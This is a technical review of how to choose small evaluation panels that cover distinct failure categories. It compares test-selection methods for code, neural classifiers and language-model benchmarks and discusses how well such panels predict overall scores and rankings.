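|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The number of programs to keep is the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be made by adding or subtracting multiples of the others. Row Y is the sum of X and Z, so the rank is two. Several pairs meet this condition, and Luo and colleagues choose the one with the least overlap, measured as the number of tests that both programs fail divided by the number that at least one fails. The overlap is 1/2 for X and Y, 1/2 for Y and Z, and 0 for X and Z, so they keep X and Z.

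Coverage gives a different answer if each test votes for the programs that fail it. Tests 2 and 3 vote for Y, and no program fails test 1, so Y alone covers every test that any panel could. Once Y is in the panel, X and Z each have a marginal gain of zero.

The extra program can be useful. If a language model writes only test 2, that test catches Y, so a panel containing just Y gives the model a perfect score. On a panel of X and Z it scores 50%, which shows that it has missed the mistake test 3 would find. Similarly, when one evaluation case reveals two kinds of failure, a team that records only a pass or a fail can't tell which fault the model has. Grading each failure category separately solves this without adding a case.

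Rank does limit how many tests are needed for full coverage. In any such table, some set of tests no larger than the rank catches every program that the full set catches. Every other test's results are a combination of the results in this smaller set, so a program that passes the smaller set passes every test. Fewer tests may be enough. Another of Luo and colleagues' examples has a rank of three, but two of its tests catch all four faulty programs.

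Finding the most varied set is NP-hard, so the search starts from a random set of the right size, makes the swap that reduces the average overlap most, and repeats until no swap helps. It runs from up to 1,000 starting points and keeps the best result. TC-Bench contains 9,347 faulty programs, less than 2% of the original submissions, across 877 problems.

On 100 of these problems, one method of writing tests caught almost all the faulty programs in the full collection but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. A random sample of 20 programs per problem gave scores close to the full collection's. This is good evidence that repeated failures can hide a weakness in a method, and that a smaller random sample doesn't reveal it.

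This result is weaker evidence for diversity, because TC-Bench is also harder in other ways. Luo and colleagues first removed every program that failed more than 80% of the tests, and such programs are easy to catch. Their overlap measure probably also favours programs that fail few tests, since their failures have less chance to overlap. Difficulty alone can lower the scores, as an earlier benchmark that simply took five programs passing at least 60% of the tests produced lower scores than TC-Bench did.

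### Counting distinct faults in classifiers

Studies of neural networks that classify images or text come closer to answering the question, because some of them count distinct faults as well as errors. Usually, a team has thousands of unlabelled inputs but can label only a few hundred. It can choose inputs the network will probably get wrong, or inputs that differ from one another.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 test selection methods in 30 settings. The neural networks recognised handwritten digits, detected malicious Android apps, judged whether film reviews were positive, or predicted steering angles for a car. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. A clustering algorithm then grouped the errors, and each cluster counted as one fault.

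They tested whether the clusters corresponded to different problems by retraining networks on 85% of the errors in one cluster. Depending on the data, this corrected on average 67% to 87% of the remaining errors in that cluster, but only 16% to 32% of those in other clusters. So the problems seem to be different, though not completely separate.

The table gives averages for the 22 classification settings. The average panel had 125 inputs.

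| Method | What it looks for | Errors | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | Inputs close to examples of another class | 105 | 10.2 |
| Entropy | Inputs the network is unsure about | 59 | 7.1 |
| DeepGini | Inputs the network is unsure about | 59 | 6.9 |
| Geometric diversity | Inputs that differ from one another | 16 | 2.7 |
| Random | Nothing in particular | 16 | 2.7 |
| Neuron coverage | Inputs that activate many of the network's neurons | 9 | 2.2 |

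Selecting probable errors worked much better than selecting varied inputs, which did no better than chance. DeepGini calculates uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities the network gives to each class. With two classes, an even split scores 0.5 and a split of 99% to 1% scores about 0.02. Distance-based surprise instead uses the network's internal activity, dividing the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. A high score suggests the input lies near a boundary between classes.

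Neuron coverage, which resembles the Chamberlin–Courant rule with neurons as the voters, is not a dependable way to cover faults. It did worse than random selection on classification networks but best on networks that predict steering angles, where it found 11.9 clusters on average, compared with about 7.5 for random selection and 7.3 for geometric diversity. Distance-based surprise, entropy and DeepGini don't work on networks that predict a number, such as a steering angle.

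A panel can find more errors without finding more kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues also tested one network on panels of 500 to 1,000 film reviews.

| Method | Errors | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 610 | 2.7 |
| Random | 109 | 2.8 |
| Distribution-aware selection | 193 | 16.7 |

The method that found the most errors found no more clusters than random selection did, which is the clearest case in these studies of a panel filling up with repeats. Distribution-aware selection combines uncertain inputs that resemble the training data with a random choice of inputs that don't. It found six times as many clusters with less than a third as many errors.

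The cluster counts should be read with some caution. The clustering algorithm treats isolated errors as noise, so it may not count a failure that appears only once in a panel, which could penalise methods that spread out their choices. Also, in one malware setting, the reported average for random selection is 4.25 clusters from 0.25 errors, which can't be right.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, counted faults in a way that is fairer to varied panels. They clustered all of a network's known failures in advance and credited a panel with every cluster from which it contained at least one failure. This is the coverage score with fault clusters as the voters, although none of the methods they compared tried to maximise it directly. They then divided the number of clusters found by the most that a panel of that size could find. Multiplying their scores back into counts gives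 these results for the smallest panels:

| Image collection | Fault clusters | Images chosen | CAFD | DATIS | DeepGini | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 319 | 100 | 75 | 68 | 61 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 690 | 100 | 78 | 68 | 68 | 63 |
| ImageNet | 5,801 | 500 | 405 | 375 | 380 | 330 |

CAFD, the paper's own method, learns to predict failures from the network's output, the labels of similar training images, and objects or other features that often appear in images the network gets wrong. DATIS uses the labels of similar training images. RTS combines uncertainty with diversity, but in 18 comparisons with DeepGini it tied once and lost the rest. CAFD's lead of 75 to 68 on CIFAR-10 means it found 10% more clusters. The paper calls this a 22% improvement, apparently because CAFD closed 22% of the gap between 68 and a perfect 100.

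CAFD scores each image separately, regardless of how much it differs from images already chosen. It may still have done well because the collections contain hundreds or thousands of fault clusters, so two failures in a small panel seldom have the same cause. The errors in the film reviews seem much more concentrated. If this explanation is right, coverage selection should help most when a few common failures dominate the pool and least when almost every failure is different. A team can check this by counting how many categories of failure appear among the cases its model fails most often.

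Researchers disagree about which methods are worth testing. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left out surprise-based methods because earlier research had found them weak, but one of these methods came first in Zhang and colleagues' classification tests. Abbasishahkoo's team also left out random selection, and they excluded a search method that combines uncertainty with geometric diversity because it was too slow for large collections.

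There is less evidence for language models. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated earlier experiments on 17 models trained to classify computer code, for example by whether it has a security flaw. Uncertainty was again a good guide to early failures, but the results varied a lot between tasks and models. The study counted failures rather than kinds of failure. It also left out models that write code, because the usual measures of uncertainty are for a single label and don't directly apply to a long answer.

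None of this is strong evidence against covering failure categories. Geometric diversity measures how different the inputs are, not whether they cause different failures, and most inputs in these experiments caused no failure. An approval table already records which cases can reveal a failure, so the coverage rule doesn't waste places on cases that reveal none. But a team has to build that table first. It might use uncertainty to find failures efficiently, sort them into categories, and then choose a panel for coverage.

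### Code coverage and requirement coverage

Software testers have studied coverage for much longer. They often measure which lines or branches of a program a set of tests runs, then try to remove tests without reducing that coverage. This is the set cover problem, with the lines or branches as the voters.

Early results conflicted. *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Wong and colleagues, 1995) found that smaller sets of tests with the same coverage caught almost as many faults. *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection Capabilities of Test Suites* (Rothermel and colleagues, 1998) found that reducing sets this way could severely weaken their ability to catch faults. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Among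 sets of the same size, those with higher coverage were only somewhat better at catching faults.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a reduced test set can miss a fault. The task is to write a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary. If n is greater than m, the function should return −1. A faulty program leaves out this last requirement. A test with n = 1 and m = 5 runs every line of the program and passes. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 exposes the fault, but it runs no new lines because the code for that case is missing. Its marginal gain is therefore zero, and a method that counts lines would discard it.

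Tambon and colleagues therefore count requirements in the task description instead. They split the description into sentences and ask a language model whether a given test follows from the description. Then they ask again while increasing the model's attention to one sentence. If this raises the probability of a "yes" by enough, they count the test as covering that requirement. Their score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. This is the coverage score with requirements as voters, tests as candidates, and approvals determined by the language model's probabilities.

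Tambon and colleagues first compared existing sets of tests for programs that a language model had written. On HumanEval+, a collection of short Python problems, sets of three tests with full coverage had a higher estimated chance of catching a faulty program than sets of three with no coverage. The difference was 39 percentage points when the language model Qwen2.5-Coder judged coverage and 15 points when Gemma3 did. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder contest problems, the differences were only 7 and 9 points, and they vanished for larger sets because these already caught most faults. This is some of the best evidence for choosing a panel by coverage, since it separates the effect of coverage from that of the number of tests. But it is a statistical association, and Tambon and colleagues didn't use greedy selection to choose the sets.

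In a second experiment, another language model, GPT-4.1-nano, was asked to add tests. Its prompt included either the requirements that the existing tests had missed or the faulty program with the missed lines marked.

| Collection | Faulty programs | Caught with missed requirements | Caught with missed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 43 | 16 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 39 | 16 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't come only from what the tests covered. The model that saw the faulty program may have copied its mistakes into the answers that the tests expected. On HumanEval+, its tests made 54 of the 88 programs behave differently from a correct one but caught only 16. The experiment also had no group in which the model wrote extra tests without guidance, so it can't show how much the list of missed requirements helped. It also tested writing new cases rather than selecting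 them from a pool.

The two kinds of guidance found partly different faults. Guidance based on missed lines found four faulty programs on HumanEval+ and five on LiveCodeBench that guidance based on missed requirements did not. The combined totals were 47 of 88 and 44 of 68, respectively.

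## Does a panel chosen for coverage also predict overall scores?

Most research on choosing small test sets aims to predict a model's score on the full collection of tests, or how several models would rank on it. A panel chosen for coverage greatly overrepresents rare failures, so its raw results are a poor guide to how often a model fails.

### One common failure and nine rare ones

Suppose a pool has 1,000 cases and each tests for one failure category. Of these, 910 test for wrong arithmetic, and nine rare categories have ten cases each. A model fails 10% of the arithmetic cases and half of the rare ones, which makes 91 + 45 = 136 failures, or 13.6% of the pool. On a panel with one case per category, the model will fail 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6 of the ten cases on average. This is a raw failure rate of about 46%, more than three times the rate for the pool.

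To correct this, the team can weight each result by its category's share of the pool, so that the arithmetic case counts for 0.91 and each rare case for 0.01. If the team drew each case at random within its category, the weighted estimate is right on average:

0.91 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.136

But no single panel of ten can give an estimate close to this. The arithmetic case carries nearly all the weight, so the estimate is between 0% and 9% if the model passes that case and between 91% and 100% if it fails. Ten cases drawn at random from the whole pool would give a better estimate, though they would miss most of the rare categories.

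Adding more arithmetic cases solves the problem:

| Panel | Standard error, in percentage points | Rare categories covered, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, one per category, weighted | 27 | 9 |
| 10 cases at random | 11 | 0.9 on average |
| 30 cases, 21 for arithmetic and one per rare category, weighted | 6 | 9 |
| 30 cases at random | 6 | 2.4 on average |

With 30 places, the team can cover every category and still estimate the overall failure rate about as well as a random panel would.

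But weights can't correct for how the team chose cases within a category. Coverage selection takes only ticked cases, which are harder than average if the ticks come from earlier models' failures. Suppose earlier models failed only 300 of the 910 arithmetic cases, and all 91 of the new model's arithmetic failures are among those 300. The new model then fails 30% of the ticked arithmetic cases, and the weighted estimate rises from 13.6% to about 32%. A weight of 0.30 for arithmetic would fix this, but only because the model passes every unticked case, which the team can't know without running some of them.

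Weights based on the pool's own shares are right for predicting the score on the pool, but weights for predicting failures in real use require a record of what users ask. A case that reveals several categories also has no obvious weight. An alternative to weighting is to predict the model's result on every case and use the panel to correct the predictions. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation* recommends this for image classifiers. Its "difference estimator" starts from the average prediction and adjusts it by the average error found in the sample.

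A bias matters less when a team only wants to compare models. If a panel lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. Studies of small test sets often report both the error in the scores and how well the panel preserves the full test set's ranking, because a panel can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

Smola studies which whole benchmarks to run on a new model so that a formula can predict its scores on the rest. Each benchmark is both a candidate and a voter. Facility location credits each benchmark with its correlation to the most similar benchmark in the selection, and counts negative correlations as zero. A closely related method, explained variance, also counts what several selected benchmarks predict together.

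Smola compared these two with five other selectors on 11 tables of public scores. Two of the five come from information theory: entropy favours benchmarks whose scores are hard to predict from one another, and mutual information measures how much information the selected scores give about the others. Of the remaining three, one picks the benchmarks with the highest average correlation, another uses the main patterns in the scores (principal components), and the third chooses at random. For each table, Smola repeatedly held back some of the models, selected benchmarks using the rest, and predicted the held-back models' missing scores.

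The table shows the results for five selected benchmarks. R² is the share of the variation in the missing scores that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the past models' average score.

| Score table | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 subjects of MMLU | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
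| 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| 49 benchmarks from papers and model reports | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Across 32 combinations of score table and selection size, facility location was never significantly worse than five of the other selectors, and it was significantly better than each of them in 15 to 22 combinations. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six combinations, by at most 0.005. Some of the tables share data, so the 32 results aren't independent. In the last row, too few models had scores in common to estimate the correlations, and no method was significantly better than random choice.

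The advantage over random choice also shrinks as the selection grows. On the text-embedding tasks, it fell from 0.157 with one benchmark to 0.023 with five, which was no longer significant. Small differences between selectors are also somewhat suspect. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy for small selections, but Smola withdrew the recommendation after finding that rounding errors had decided entropy's first pick.

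This is good evidence that coverage helps predict scores, but a selection that predicts well can leave out unusual failures. Smola imagines seven benchmarks as an illustration. Three are nearly identical chemistry tests, two are other tests, one is a slightly noisy average of those two, and one is an outlier that correlates with none of the others. Facility location picks a chemistry test and then the average, because these represent the most other benchmarks. Entropy picks a chemistry test and then the outlier. The outlier is a poor choice for predicting scores because it represents only itself, but it could be the better choice for a team looking for distinct failures, since it may well reveal some that the other tests can't.

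Some of Smola's other results apply more directly to failure coverage, including how close greedy selection came to the best possible selection. For panels of three benchmarks, Smola could check every combination on the four tables above. Greedy selection for facility location averaged at least 98.8% of the best score on each table and reached 96.1% in the worst run. The theoretical guarantee for three picks is only 70.4%. These results suggest that the worst cases in the theory are uncommon, although greedy selection may do less well on real approval tables than on correlations, which vary smoothly.

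Greedy selection can also account for different costs, which matters when a pool mixes short questions with long agent tasks. At each step, the cost-aware version adds the item with the largest marginal gain per unit of cost that fits the remaining budget. It then keeps either the finished selection or the best single item that fits the full budget, whichever scores higher. The result is guaranteed to score at least about 32% of the best possible score within the budget, half the usual 63% guarantee. This holds for both ordinary coverage and facility location.

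MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. With a budget of 1% of all the questions, the method that accounted for subject size reached an R² of 0.836, compared with 0.373 for greedy selection that ignored size and 0.707 for random choice. Taking the smallest subjects first came within 0.008 of that method's R² at every budget tested. Favoring small cases probably wouldn't work for failure coverage, where a small case can't replace the only one that reveals a data leak.

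Smola also tested selections that ignored a whole group of benchmarks. On the text-embedding tasks and the combined leaderboards, these selections predicted the missing group no better than random ones did. When Smola gave the missing group votes but still barred its members from selection, R² for that group on the text-embedding tasks rose from 0.668 to 0.707. Similarly, a panel chosen without votes from a failure category should predict that category no better than a random panel does.

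### Choosing single cases by coverage

Selecting whole benchmarks is easier in one respect, because a benchmark's score averages over many questions and is much less noisy than the result of a single case. Smola compared the two approaches once, using the same number of questions per model for each. Whole benchmarks chosen by facility location predicted the full set of scores better than single questions drawn at random, once each model answered at least 800 questions. This comparison doesn't show how well carefully chosen single questions would have done.

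*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) applies greedy coverage to individual questions. The voters are neurons inside one language model, usually Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron approves a question if it contributes strongly enough to at least one word or word fragment of the model's answer. Greedy selection picks questions that together activate as many different neurons as possible.

Experiments with the method used four benchmarks and 17 models. The table compares panels that cover 80% of the neurons activated by the full benchmark with random panels of the same size. Kendall's τ is 1 when the panel ranks the models exactly as the full benchmark does. The error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores on the panel and on the full benchmark.

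| Benchmark | Questions in the panel | τ, coverage | τ, random | Error, coverage | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 446 (33.8%) | 0.963 | 0.946 | 1.99 | 1.03 |
| ARC (science) | 332 (28.3%) | 0.956 | 0.938 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 125 (1.2%) | 0.923 | 0.911 | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2,082 (14.8%) | 0.985 | 0.968 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

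Coverage preserved the ranking slightly better than random choice on all four benchmarks, but nearly doubled the error in the scores on GSM8K. The contrast was sharper with only 100 GSM8K questions, where coverage had a τ of 0.959 against 0.874 for random choice, but an error of 4.07 points against 2.88. One would expect this if the panel's mix of questions differed from the full benchmark's in a way that affected most models similarly.

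The results depend on which model's neurons serve as voters. When Wang and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, τ fell to 0.888, well below the value for random selection, and the error rose to 10.85 points. They found that some of the selected questions were too easy to reveal differences between models. They had used Qwen2.5 for HellaSwag from the start because safety restrictions made Llama perform badly on it.

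*EffiEval* also reports that its MMLU panel includes all 57 subjects, while two published sets of about 100 questions include only 46 and 37. But a random panel of 2,082 questions would almost certainly include every subject too, since even the smallest subject has 100 questions. A panel that covers many neurons may also miss failures. In the experiments on classifiers, selecting by neuron coverage found fewer faults than random selection did. *EffiEval* is therefore evidence that greedily choosing individual cases for coverage can produce a panel that ranks models well, but it doesn't show that such a panel finds more kinds of failure.

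Wang and colleagues point out that coverage can distort the original mix of questions. They also note that preserving a benchmark's ranking may be the wrong goal if the benchmark tests the same ability repeatedly, and a team looking for distinct failures has good reason to agree.

### Removing similar prompts

Another way to choose varied cases is to avoid picking any two that are too similar. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* converts each prompt to an embedding and links every pair of prompts closer than a chosen threshold. It then looks for the largest set of prompts with no links between them. It tests 2,558 combinations of embedding model, distance measure, threshold and search method across four benchmarks and 66 models.

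How well a subset preserves the full ranking depends mainly on the threshold. If only the closest 10% or 20% of pairs count as too similar, the method removes 64% to 82% of the prompts, and Spearman's ρ, another measure on which 1 means identical rankings, averages 0.97 to 0.98. If the closest 95% count as too similar, only about 11 prompts remain and ρ falls to 0.67. Even at the mildest setting, a subset and the full benchmark agree on only about four of the five best models on average.

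The study also compares its recommended version, which uses the 20% threshold, with 1,000 random subsets of exactly the same size.

| Benchmark | Prompts kept | ρ, similar prompts removed | ρ, random | Error, similar prompts removed | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
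| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Removing similar prompts was no better than random choice for the ranking and clearly worse for the scores. It spread the subset more evenly over subjects, without using subject labels. On the three benchmarks that have these labels, the subset was more balanced than at least 92% of the random ones. In one MMLU-Pro subset, for example, the share of mathematics fell from 12.5% to 6.4% while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. This rebalancing helps explain the larger errors, and weighting the subjects back to their original shares might remove some of them.

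The study's most relevant test for failure coverage was whether similar prompts can replace each other. It paired each removed prompt with its nearest remaining neighbour and counted how often a model got both right or both wrong. This happened for 58.2% of model results on GPQA, compared with 57.7% for pairs that only had the same subject and difficulty. The difference was even smaller on MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH. Similar wording therefore adds almost no information about shared failures beyond subject and difficulty, which is a strong reason not to use text similarity in place of an approval table.

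### Choosing the cases on which models disagree

Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) argue in *DISCO* that "promoting diversity among samples is not essential" and that a useful case is one to which models respond differently. Their method scores each case separately by how much a group of models disagrees on it, selects the highest-scoring cases, and predicts a new model's overall score from its answers to them. According to the *DISCO* slides, this can reduce computation by up to 99.3% with an error of 1–2%.

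The argument makes sense for predicting scores, because a case that every model passes or every model fails can't help distinguish strong models from weak ones. But a case that every model fails can matter a great deal to a team looking for failures. One way to measure disagreement is to count the pairs of models with different results. With 20 models, a case that ten fail has 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs, a case that only one fails has 19, and a case that all 20 fail has none. Selecting cases by disagreement would therefore tend to leave out both rare failures and failures that every model shares. In *FailureScope*, for example, disagreement among the four leading models would be zero for the many tasks that all four failed.

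Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also select single cases for prediction, but penalise repetition. Their greedy method, mRMR, starts with the question whose results carry the most information about models' overall scores. It then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of that information to its average overlap with the questions already chosen. A regression fitted to earlier models then predicts a new model's overall score from its results on the panel.

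On benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, mRMR gave smaller errors and better rankings than the other methods tested, including random choice, as long as results from at least 30 earlier models were available. Versions of mRMR that did not account for overlap did worse. That seems to conflict with *DISCO*'s claim about diversity, but *DISCO* can use the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, while mRMR uses only the scores.

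Like *DISCO*, mRMR favours cases that divide the models. Bowyer and colleagues found that it mostly picks questions of medium difficulty. A question that one of 30 models fails can carry at most 0.21 bits of information about overall scores, while one that 15 fail can carry up to 1 bit, so mRMR tends to leave out questions that few models fail.

With very few earlier models, mRMR couldn't reliably identify the informative questions. The smallest errors then came from a method that groups questions by their estimated difficulty and related properties, and picks a representative from each group. This gives some support to broad coverage when a team has little data, although the method was worse at ranking models. For scores on a continuous scale, such as the quality of a summary, mRMR wasn't consistently better than trying 10,000 random panels and keeping the one that predicted best.

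### Is careful selection worth the trouble?

Much of the improvement in these studies comes from the prediction step. Bowyer and colleagues kept the panels chosen by two older methods, replaced only the prediction formula with a regression, and got considerably better predictions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They similarly found that drawing questions at random and fitting a regression to earlier models' results beat most of the methods that chose questions carefully.

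The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Bowyer and colleagues also beat this random baseline, but with a more flexible regression and a selection method that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt don't appear to have tested. A team that only wants an overall score can sensibly start with a random panel and a regression. More careful selection may help further if the team has results from enough earlier models.

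None of this counts against choosing cases for failure coverage, because none of these experiments measured how many kinds of failure a panel revealed.

### Models unlike the earlier ones

A regression assumes that new models will behave like the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that every method became markedly less accurate when the new models were stronger than those used to fit it, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample. A method they introduced, which corrects the sample average with predictions, consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, but usually not by much. They conclude that prediction fails on new models of unknown ability, where it is most needed.

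Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method, which overestimated the scores of the weakest models and underestimated those of the strongest. A model much better or worse than the earlier ones may pass or fail every question in the panel, so they advise against using such panels for those models. When they tested on stronger models, a method that corrects its predictions with a random sample did best.

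The results for whole benchmarks are somewhat more encouraging. Smola chose five benchmarks using 30 models from the first release of HELM Lite and predicted the scores of 61 later ones. Facility location reached an R² of 0.718, against 0.382 for random choice. On a large public leaderboard split at January 2025, facility location reached 0.736 and random choice 0.655. But some of this accuracy came from detecting that the later models were better overall. When R² was measured against the later models' own average, facility location's HELM Lite figure fell to 0.371, still the highest of any method. On a collection from the research group Epoch AI, where new models scored far above old ones, the best method changed with the cutoff date.

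The plain average of a random sample avoids this problem. It is right on average for any model, however strong, because the draw doesn't depend on how earlier models performed. The same is true of the weighted panel of 30 cases in the arithmetic example if the team draws each case at random from its whole category, not just from the cases that earlier models failed.
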